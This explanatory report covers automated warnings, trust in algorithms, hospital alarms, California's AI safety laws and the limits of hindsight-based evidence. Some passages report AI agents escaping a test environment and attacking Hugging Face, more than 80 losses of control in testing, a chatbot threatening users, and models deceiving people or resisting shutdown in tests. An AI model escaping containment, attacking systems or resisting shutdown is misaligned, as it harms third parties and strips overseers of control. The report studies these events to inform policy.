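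On 30 October OpenAI announced further changes. ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence, and the company may suspend the account if this happens repeatedly. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first of OpenAI's regular safety reports is due in early 2027. Geist had asked for companies to disclose their standards and publish yearly totals of their referrals. OpenAI has so far promised "relevant data" without specifying which data it will include.

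Others want the law to set the rules. Eby has called for a national threshold for reporting, and The Logic reports that Canadian ministers threatened to legislate if OpenAI did not change its protocols. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, argues that voluntary promises cannot replace enforceable standards while companies choose their own thresholds and face no penalty for choosing badly. A common threshold would at least take the choice away from a company worried about its image. But it would have to specify how probable an attack must be, and requiring an "imminent" attack would repeat the original problem.

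### Experiments on trusting machines

If people tend to dismiss warnings because they come from a machine, better detectors won't help much. Psychologists have found that people sometimes trust machines too little and sometimes too much.

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described the first problem in 2015 and called it algorithm aversion. In one of their experiments, people used application details to predict how well business students would do. They could earn a bonus for accuracy and had to choose between their own predictions and a statistical model's. About two-thirds of those who had not seen the model at work chose it, compared with about a quarter of those who had watched it make predictions, some of them wrong. The model was more accurate than the participants, but they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistakes.

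Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite in 2019. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them a second estimate and let them revise their guess. Everyone saw the same second estimate, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. Those who thought it came from an algorithm moved 45 per cent of the way towards it on average, and the others moved 30 per cent. For a first guess of 150 pounds and a second estimate of 170, those are moves of nine pounds and six pounds.

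The two results are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. People seem willing to trust a machine until they see it fail. This is a problem for anyone who monitors rare dangers, since the detector in the example above would make about 1,100 mistakes for every success. Logg and colleagues also found that national security professionals relied on algorithms less than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. People in such jobs are the most likely to receive a warning about an attack.

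More recent experiments have used large language models, and the most relevant one tested warnings in real clinics. In 2025 researchers from OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan company, studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. A system based on GPT-4o checked the notes as clinicians wrote them and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for serious problems. Only some of the clinicians could see the signals. At first, those clinicians left red warnings unresolved in 35 to 40 per cent of visits. After managers began coaching them and tracking their use of the system, the figure fell to about 20 per cent, while it stayed near 40 per cent among clinicians who saw no signals. Reviewers found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the group with warnings. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but the result fits the view that managers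 can teach people to heed automated warnings.

People can also trust automated advice too much. In another study from 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six pieces of advice. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on diagnosis and the others 85 per cent, even though all 44 had taken a course on using AI critically.

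Members of the public did worse for a different reason. Andrew Bean and colleagues reported in 2026 on 1,298 British adults who read descriptions of medical problems and decided what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models given the descriptions directly named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used any source they liked. The models had mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations, so many users received the right answer but didn't act on it, and they had no easy way to tell it from the other suggestions.

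All three studies used models that developers have since improved on. Better models should make fewer errors, but doctors who rarely see a mistake have less reason to check, so the remaining errors could be harder to catch.

### Alarms in hospitals

Hospitals have the longest record of people dealing with automated warnings. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination. In a 2006 review of studies, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of these alerts.

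Many overrides of medical alerts are justified. Karen Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts in American outpatient clinics in 2014. Clinicians overrode about 53 per cent of them, and the researchers judged about half of a sample of these overrides to be appropriate. The other half are worrying because doctors who have learned to click past useless alerts may click past a vital one too, a problem known as alert fatigue. In a 2017 study of 112 clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30 per cent with each additional reminder during a patient's visit.

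A warning system can also be much less accurate than its maker claims. Hundreds of American hospitals used software from the company Epic to alert doctors to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it independently on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The system flagged 6,971 patients, of whom only about 12 per cent had sepsis, and missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly. Epic objected that the researchers had not adjusted the system to their hospital, as customers were supposed to do.

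A doctor would have been sensible to ignore most of those alerts. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University studied a sepsis alert they had developed, at five other hospitals. They reported in 2022 that clinicians evaluated 89 per cent of its alerts and confirmed 38 per cent of those. Patients whose doctors confirmed an alert within three hours were about three percentage points less likely to die. Doctors who respond quickly may also give better care in other ways, so the alert may not account for the whole difference. But the contrast with Michigan suggests that clinicians will respond to automated warnings that are often right.

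### The Wuhan notice and the fate of machine warnings

On 31 December 2019 the Canadian company BlueDot warned its clients about an outbreak of pneumonia in Wuhan. Its software had picked up a Chinese news report, and its staff had checked the result. Journalists later praised BlueDot for giving its warning nine days before the World Health Organization (WHO), which would make this a clear case of officials being slower than an automated system.

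The comparison is misleading because it uses a WHO statement of 9 January. The WHO's office in China had noticed the Wuhan health authority's announcement on 31 December, the same day as BlueDot. Another automated system, HealthMap in Boston, sent an alert late on 30 December but rated the outbreak only three out of five for seriousness. Human editors at ProMED, a disease-reporting service, published a more detailed notice about half an hour later.

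The automated systems had picked up what people in Wuhan had already written. One of them, the eye doctor Li Wenliang, warned his colleagues on 30 December, and the police reprimanded him four days later. Officials everywhere still lacked the most important fact, that the disease was spreading from person to person. China confirmed this only on 20 January, and a faster alert about the first cases could not have shown it. Human and automated warnings arrived within hours of each other, and neither led most governments to act quickly.

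Tumbler Ridge is also poor evidence that people ignore warnings because they come from machines. OpenAI's staff took the flag seriously enough to read the conversations, debate them and ban the account. The warning failed when the company had to decide whether to tell anyone outside. A school counsellor with the same suspicion and rule might well have kept quiet too. The failure resembles institutional ignorance, since the suspicion existed inside OpenAI but never reached the police, who could have investigated it.

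Automation does increase the number of warnings. Lucy Deane could inspect only a few factories, so her reports on asbestos could not have overwhelmed the Factory Department. A detector can easily produce 100,000 warnings, and the people who receive them soon learn that most are wrong. They will then reasonably judge each new warning by the record of earlier ones, and will sometimes dismiss a correct one, with disastrous results.

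One practical advantage of automated flags is that they can stay on file. If a company loosens its criteria, it can automatically recheck old flags against the new criteria and send reviewers only the cases where the result has changed.

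## California's AI laws and the dispute over evidence

Just as OpenAI's staff had to decide how sure they should be before telling the police about one user, California's legislators have argued over how much evidence of danger they need before regulating the most powerful AI models.

### The vetoed bill and the expert report

In August 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener about AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor each year and be able to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure.

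Pho (2026) recalls in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress intervened, unusually, in a state bill. Zoe Lofgren and others wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, writing that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill ignored smaller models, which might be just as dangerous.

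The lack of evidence was a reason to hesitate over the part of SB 1047 that could forbid a company to release a model. It was a weaker argument against the audits and incident reports, which Newsom vetoed along with the rest of the bill, because they would have produced some of the evidence he wanted.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill but rejected the idea that only harm that has already happened counts as evidence. It argued that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. The report also pointed out that the evidence had grown since the veto. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices make known biological threats.

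Three histories shaped their advice, including those of tobacco and energy. From 1966, American law required a single mild line of warning on each cigarette packet, and tobacco companies resisted stronger versions, such as a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps, yet oil companies continued to stress uncertainty in public.

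The third history, the early internet, involved no deception. Researchers were warning about weak computer security by the 1970s. In 1988 a student released a program that he meant only to count the machines on the network, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them. The weaknesses were still there when the internet became a commercial network, and by then they were much harder to remove. The experts concluded that early rules matter because later ones may come too late, but they did not estimate how far stricter security might have slowed the internet's growth.

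They recommended a policy of "trust but verify". Companies would publish information about their safety practices, outsiders would check it, and the state would collect incident reports and protect whistleblowers.

### What SB 53 requires

Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, based on these recommendations. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

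| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with an unreasonable risk | Developer may not release it | No ban, but developer must publish its approach to risk |
| Independent audit | Every year | None |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| When a loss of control counts as an incident | If it clearly raises the risk of critical harm | If it causes death or injury |
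| Whistleblowers protected | Employees, and contractors who work on these risks | Employees who work on these risks |

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. An earlier version included independent audits. Without them, the state has followed the experts' advice to trust companies much more closely than their advice to verify what companies say. An analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill sets no standards for developers' disclosures and only requires them to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

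Two other states will go further from January 2027. New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers, a financial news site. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and the law firm Morrison Foerster says the state's law is the first in the country to do so.

### How much evidence a rule needs

Some researchers supported Newsom's reasoning. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 others argued in a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They wanted more research on marginal risk, the additional danger AI poses compared with older tools such as search engines.

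The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the probabilities themselves. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses have burned. Nobody has a similar record for AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks, so in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) they call the idea of estimating its risk "not meaningful". If they are right, nobody can reliably estimate the probability *p* in the test *pL* > *C*.

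Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote both works and reply that the existing evidence is skewed, so a high standard of evidence will consistently leave certain risks neglected. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily check whether a model insults a group of people, but subtler prejudice often remains after training removes the insults.

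Their third example is less accurate. They write that Challenger's nine successful launches led engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth, but engineers gave the warnings and managers overruled them. The example still supports their main point, because those managers treated past success as evidence of safety.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, much like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how they do it, much like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce evidence.

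A small extension of the test *pL* > *C* supports them. Suppose that a type of AI model has a 10 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and that restricting it would cost $2 billion in lost benefits. Restriction is worthwhile only if the chance of damage is above 20 per cent, so regulators should not yet restrict it. Now suppose that a reporting rule costs *K* and that, if the model is dangerous, the rule has a chance *s* of revealing this in time. Regulators who learn of the danger can pay *C* to avoid *L*, which saves *L* − *C*. The reporting rule is therefore worthwhile, on average, when

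*ps*(*L* − *C*) > *K*

If the rule costs $50 million and would reveal the danger half the time, it saves $400 million on average. It would be worth having at any probability of danger above 1.25 per cent, far below the 20 per cent needed to justify a restriction. This assumes that reports cause no false alarms and that regulators act on them. The result also depends heavily on *s*. If companies disclose so little that the rule has only a 1 per cent chance of revealing the danger, the average saving falls to $8 million, less than the rule costs. Casper and colleagues are therefore too quick to call the downside of one such rule, registering large models, "practically negligible", because even a cheap rule can cost more than it saves if it reveals too little.

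The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. The 2024 article applied its high standard only to far-reaching policy, and also called for incident reporting and a registry. Narayanan and Kapoor have recommended policies that would help even if the risk of catastrophe is negligible. Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report, which recommends policies that generate evidence. The two sides still disagree about how much proof a ban should need, and whether people who ask for more evidence mainly want to delay regulation.

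Casper and colleagues complain that the 2024 article did not list five authors' ties to companies that regulation might affect. One of the five was a vice president at Meta. The article later acknowledged that it had left out some affiliations. It should have disclosed these ties, but they do not make its argument wrong.

SB 53 comes close to a compromise, because nearly all the duties it imposes are process rules. It at least partly meets about half of the 15 goals that Casper and colleagues propose, including internal risk assessments, security plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. When they compared governments in February 2025, the United States had fully met only one of the goals, by setting up an AI safety institute, while the European Union had at least partly met 14.

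### Whether AI resembles tobacco and oil

Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess which of three statements comes from the AI debate. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act without "reasonably positive evidence" about tobacco. Another is from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the AI statement is from Lofgren's letter. Their similarity proves little, since an honest sceptic and a paid one would use much the same words. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not accusing AI companies of having the tobacco and oil companies' motives.

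The strongest resemblance is that AI companies know much more about their models than anyone else does, as cigarette makers did about smoke. In a 2024 index of 14 major developers, openness scores averaged 31 per cent on how they reduce risks and 15 per cent on the effects of their models in use. Companies also have a legal incentive not to write dangers down, which compulsory records would weaken. Casper and colleagues quote a guide for businesses which warns that an engineer's helpful email about a design fault may later be used against the company in court.

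But the evidence of harm is very different. By 1964 researchers had counted the excess deaths among smokers, whereas nobody has observed a catastrophe caused by AI. Fossil fuels are a closer parallel because their worst damage also lay in the future, but climate scientists could calculate the warming from physics and check their forecasts against temperatures. AI researchers have seen models deceive people or resist shutdown in tests, but they have no tested theory of how often such behaviour would lead to disaster.

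AI also has much larger benefits than cigarettes, so restricting it would sacrifice more. On the other hand, smokers can quit, but an AI disaster could harm even people who never use AI. National laws may also control AI less effectively than cigarettes because software crosses borders easily.

Rapid product changes may help AI companies even more than they helped cigarette makers. Cigarette makers introduced filter and low-tar brands while researchers were still studying older cigarettes, and they suggested that the new ones were safer. AI developers release new models within months, so by the time outsiders have shown that a model is dangerous, its maker can reply that the current one is better. Asbestos firms also said that their factories had improved, which was partly true.

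These differences make tobacco a good argument for disclosure and independent checks but a poor one for banning AI models. The tobacco case shows that companies may hide what they know, but it cannot show that AI companies know of a coming catastrophe.

### The first year of SB 53

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office describes hundreds of agents working together for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

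California's government found that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho. The reason is probably the law's definition of a critical safety incident. The National Law Review notes that a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Deception by a model can count without an injury, but only if it materially increases the risk of catastrophe. SB 53 therefore doesn't require companies to report a loss of control that is only an early warning of harm. SB 1047's definition, which depended on risk, might well have covered the attack.

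The following month, OpenAI said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

The public cannot yet know how many incidents companies have reported. The statute, in Counsel Stack's copy, exempts the reports from public records requests, and the state's first anonymised summary is due by 1 January 2027. The reports may also leave some incidents out. According to the attorney general's lawsuit, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The office does not say how serious most of these cases were.

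The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. In February it said that OpenAI had released a model with a high cybersecurity risk without safeguards that the company's own framework required. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this reading of the framework and believes it complied. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised for newer models, including assessments of loss of control. The February dispute shows a weakness in letting companies write the rules that bind them, because a company that writes an unclear rule can then argue for the meaning that suits it.

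Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53. In his complaint, he calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and missed or ignored signs in earlier weeks that agents had escaped. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

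The complaint cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, made over nearly a decade, to show that the company understood the danger. The warnings are fair evidence of what OpenAI knew. But if only companies that speak about dangers face this argument, others may say less, which is another reason to make disclosure compulsory.

### Protecting people who warn

Employees who reveal a danger that their company has not disclosed can lose their jobs. Carl Cranor, an American philosopher, described the harassment of people who gave early warnings in *Protecting early warners and late victims*, his chapter of the EEA's 2013 report, and proposed extending whistleblower laws to protect them. Herbert Needleman, who linked lead to lower IQ scores in children, had to defend himself against charges of scientific misconduct before his university cleared him in 1992. Such treatment can also discourage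 younger scientists from studying controversial hazards.

SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

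The protection is narrow, however. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people eligible and weakened the safeguards. The law covers employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a danger while doing other work may not qualify. What the employee reports must also concern a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53. The law would probably not have protected the testers who thought ChatGPT's flattering update felt slightly off. It probably would not have protected the staff who wanted to report the Tumbler Ridge account either, since eight deaths are far below its threshold of more than 50.

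The California experts had suggested wider protection. They noted that a company can break its own safety policy without breaking any law, and said legislators might protect employees who report such risks in good faith.

In October 2026 three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, accused OpenAI of dismissing them for putting safety first. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

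Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. The three feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

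Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing assigned safety work. OpenAI has not said publicly which information the researchers mishandled, and outsiders cannot check whether Balesni removed everything sensitive. Employees deciding whether to speak to an outside evaluator face the same uncertainty, so the dismissals could discourage them even if OpenAI had good grounds.

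SB 53 may not help the three much. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on that list, so the law might not protect Korbak's conversations with METR even if his account is correct. Legislators could fix this by also protecting reports to any evaluator the company has invited to investigate.

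## How far hindsight and the choice of cases distort the record

Laws that protect people who warn of danger will prevent more disasters if most disasters follow such a warning. Kroll and colleagues believe that most do, and argue that people knew of the hazards behind Challenger, Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Bhopal well beforehand.

Asbestos and vinyl chloride fit this claim, but CFCs do not. Neither does one of the paper's own examples, a machine-learning model that helped decide which American patients received extra care. It used each patient's medical costs as a measure of illness. Black patients spend far less on health care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers were worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure had hidden it.

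### Starting from the disasters

Kroll and colleagues started from disasters and looked back for warnings, as the EEA mostly did. This method can't show how many similar warnings were not followed by a disaster. Warnings are also easy to find in hindsight, because large organisations employ many people who might raise a concern. Suppose each of 200 engineers independently has a 2 per cent chance of writing down a concern about a particular part. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent, even if the part is safe.

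A vague memo found after an accident is weak evidence that the danger stood out at the time, because people may have had many other dangers to worry about. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia counted 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle or kill its crew, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. Roger Boisjoly's memo about the shuttle's O-rings was stronger evidence because he named the part and the likely result, and tests supported him.

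A study of disasters alone cannot show how often early warnings are right. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 new products turn out to be seriously harmful, and that 45 of those 50 had an early warning. Someone who studied only the 50 would correctly report that people had foreseen 90 per cent of the disasters. If 38 of the 950 safe products also had a warning, then 45 of the 83 warnings, or 54 per cent, were right. If 570 of the safe products had one, only 45 of 615, or 7 per cent, were right. The history of the 50 disasters would be the same in both cases, but officials should treat the next warning very differently.

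Even the 90 per cent would be reliable only if the 50 cases were a complete list or a random sample, and the EEA's histories are neither. They do include CFCs, but a book called *Late lessons from early warnings* is unlikely to cover many harms that arrived without any warning. The method also misses warnings that worked. Few people would have heard of Boisjoly if NASA had heeded his warning in January 1986 and delayed the Challenger launch until a warmer day.

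### Judging a warning when the outcome is known

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to think it was easier to predict than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in experiments published in 1975. In one of them, five groups of about 20 people read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Fischhoff told each of four groups that a different outcome had occurred, and did not tell the fifth how the war had ended. All five groups then estimated the probability of the four possible outcomes.

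| Outcome | Average estimate by people who did not know the outcome | Average estimate by people who believed this outcome had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Each outcome seemed 15 to 23 percentage points more likely to people who thought it had happened. At least three of the four groups had received false information, so the increase did not come simply from learning something true about the war. The groups also changed their minds about which facts in the account mattered. In later experiments, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they did not, or to guess what uninformed people would say, and their estimates were still too high.

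Hindsight also distorts memory. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. When the students later tried to recall their answers, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events that had since happened. The same bias could also have affected the advisers' estimates of a 2 to 20 per cent chance of a swine flu pandemic. If they worked out those numbers after the pandemic had not occurred, they may have been more worried at the time than they remembered.

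Hindsight also affects judgements about precautions. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave people evidence about whether a city should pay for flood protection. Of those deciding in advance, 24 per cent thought the city should pay. Of those told that a flood had then occurred, 57 per cent thought the city had been negligent not to pay.

Later memories can't distort documents written at the time of a warning, such as Lucy Deane's 1898 report on asbestos dust. But readers who know about the deaths that followed may still overestimate how convincing her report should have seemed.

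Hindsight bias matters less when the precaution was cheap, because the test *pL* > *C* is then met at a lower probability of harm. Suppose that hindsight raises a reader's estimate of that probability from 30 to 50 per cent. The reader would wrongly condemn officials for rejecting a precaution that was worthwhile only above 40 per cent, but a precaution that was worthwhile above 1 per cent would be justified on either estimate. Criticism of the British officials who never traced nine workers from one asbestos carding room is therefore fairly safe from hindsight bias, and safer than criticism of officials who did not ban a useful product.

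### Pearl Harbor and the other signals

Harremoës and colleagues mention that military intelligence has long taken precautions under uncertainty because mistakes can be catastrophic. The field also had one of the most famous failures to recognise a warning, before Japan's attack on the American fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter examined why the attack came as a surprise.

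American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages. In September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships were in each. After the attack, this request looked like preparation for bombing. But Japan was also collecting reports on ships in other ports, and much of the evidence pointed to an attack on south-east Asia or the Soviet Union. On the morning of the attack, radar operators in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft. The officer who took their call assumed these were American bombers that were due from California.

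Wohlstetter called the true clues "signals" and the misleading material "noise". She concluded that the Americans had enough relevant materials but failed to pick them out from "a plethora of irrelevant ones". After an event, she wrote, a signal is "always crystal clear", because people then know what it signaled.

Her account helps explain failures in which somebody had to decide quickly among many possible dangers, but it is a much weaker excuse for a delay of decades. British officials in 1910 had years to compare the observations of several inspectors and find out whether asbestos workers were dying, and did not have to pick asbestos out of thousands of equally worrying reports at once.

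### Accidents that nobody could have foreseen

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents would happen even if everyone paid attention to warnings. He thought serious accidents were inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear power stations. Complexity lets small failures combine in ways nobody expects, and tight coupling means that each step quickly causes the next, so there is little time to intervene.

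Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and someone had mistakenly left the valves on the backup supply closed. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A control-room light seemed to show that this valve was shut, but it showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and reduced the emergency supply. Each fault was manageable, but Perrow argued that nobody could have predicted the combination or understood it as it happened.

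Yet part of that combination had occurred before. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio, and operators there also reduced the emergency water too early. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company that had designed both reactors, warned colleagues in February 1978 that the same mistake could uncover the core of a reactor running at higher power. The company had not sent operators new instructions when the accident happened 13 months later.

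Three Mile Island was therefore unforeseeable only if a warning must describe the whole sequence of events. An earlier warning had identified the most dangerous part, and Dunn's version of it was specific enough to act on, so the accident is a poor example of one that nobody could have prevented. Perrow later said that Challenger and Bhopal were not the kind of accident his theory described.

Kroll and colleagues also cite Perrow's point that designers who had foreseen a failure would probably have redesigned the system. This is in tension with their claim that people knew the hazards beforehand. Both can be true if people knew about the separate hazards but not how they would combine.

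### What happened to warnings about drugs

Drug regulators keep better records than historians of disasters can, because they collect warnings about drugs that stay on the market as well as those that are withdrawn. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) studied drugs that at least one country withdrew, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. For each drug, they looked for the first published report of the reaction that led to its withdrawal. The median time from that report to the first withdrawal was six years, and for a quarter of the drugs the gap was 15 years or more.

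For drugs launched after 1960, the median delay between the first report of harm and withdrawal was three years. This exaggerates the improvement, because a recent drug that regulators will withdraw only after 40 years is not yet on the list. Nor was all of the six years neglect. The first report might describe a single patient, which is usually too little evidence to justify withdrawing a useful drug. Regulators often disagreed about how much evidence was enough, and 179 of the drugs were withdrawn in only one country.

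Onakpoya and colleagues used a far larger sample than the EEA did, but they also started from products that had failed. They cite an estimate that fewer than 2 per cent of the new drugs the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011 were withdrawn. Many of the drugs that stayed on the market must have had worrying reports too.

Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, started from the warnings instead. The FDA collects reports of suspected drug reactions, looks for patterns and publishes a list of possible new risks, or "signals". It published 603 between 2008 and 2019 and had reached a decision on 413 of them by December 2021. It acted on 322 of those 413 (78 per cent), nearly always by changing the drug's label, and closed the other 91 without action. Depending on the outcome of the 190 undecided signals, the final share that leads to action could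 be anywhere from 53 to 85 per cent.

That is a much better record than most people would expect of early warnings, for two reasons. By the mid-2010s the FDA was receiving more than a million reports a year and publishing about 50 signals, so its staff had discarded most of the noise before publication. A label change is also a small step, which the FDA can reasonably take on weak evidence. The 78 per cent therefore measures how often the agency acted rather than how often the drug was to blame.

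Dhodapkar and colleagues looked for later research on the signals from 2014 and 2015. They found relevant published studies on 57 signals that the FDA had resolved, and these studies corroborated the agency's action in only 17 cases. The other actions were not necessarily mistaken. *Study highlights lack of transparency in FDA's regulatory safety actions* (Schneider, 2022) reports that the researchers did not count reports of individual patients as corroboration, and that they acknowledged a formal study of a very rare reaction is unlikely. The FDA also sees data that it doesn't publish.

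Sorting warnings against harms gives four possible combinations, and each kind of research covers only some of them:

| | Harm or safety action followed | Neither followed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gave a warning | Most of the EEA's histories, all 462 withdrawn drugs and 322 FDA signals | 91 FDA signals and a few confirmed false alarms |
| Nobody gave a warning | A few histories, such as that of CFCs | No cases from either source |

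The review of 88 alleged false alarms was meant to identify warnings that were not followed by harm, but it started from critics' complaints. To count all four combinations of warning or no warning and harm or no harm, researchers have to start from a complete list of products and record both the warnings about each one and what happened later.

Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues (2023), in *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions*, examined all 174 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2015. They checked whether the agency's reviewers had disagreed during the approval process. Of the 42 drugs with a disagreement, 16 later needed a safety action, such as a new warning on the label. Of the 132 drugs without a disagreement, 82 later needed one.

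Safety actions were later taken on 38 per cent of the drugs that reviewers had argued about, compared with 62 per cent of the others. Eadie and colleagues suggest that the disagreements led the FDA to take precautions early. Drugs with a disagreement were more likely to carry the agency's most serious type of warning from the start. In a count of later harms, such successful warnings would wrongly appear as false alarms. But reviewers also disagreed about matters other than safety, so not all 82 drugs are cases of unforeseen harm.

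A Japanese study gives a more direct estimate of how often people foresee a harm. Since 2013, companies applying to sell a new drug in Japan have had to list its known and suspected risks. *Longitudinal Descriptive Analysis of Dynamic Changes in Safety Concerns* (Ishiguro, Sazawa and Nonaka, 2025) compared the lists for 38 drugs at approval with the lists eight years later. Companies wrote the first lists before anyone knew the outcome, so hindsight could not affect them.

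By the end, the lists contained 198 known risks. At approval, companies had known about 155 of them, had suspected another 14 and had not listed the remaining 29. They had therefore foreseen about a third of the 43 risks confirmed after approval. The sample is small, and it leaves out drugs whose plans ended early because sales stopped. Those drugs may have caused the worst surprises. Somebody outside the company may also have known about a risk missing from its list, so the number that nobody had foreseen may be lower than 29.

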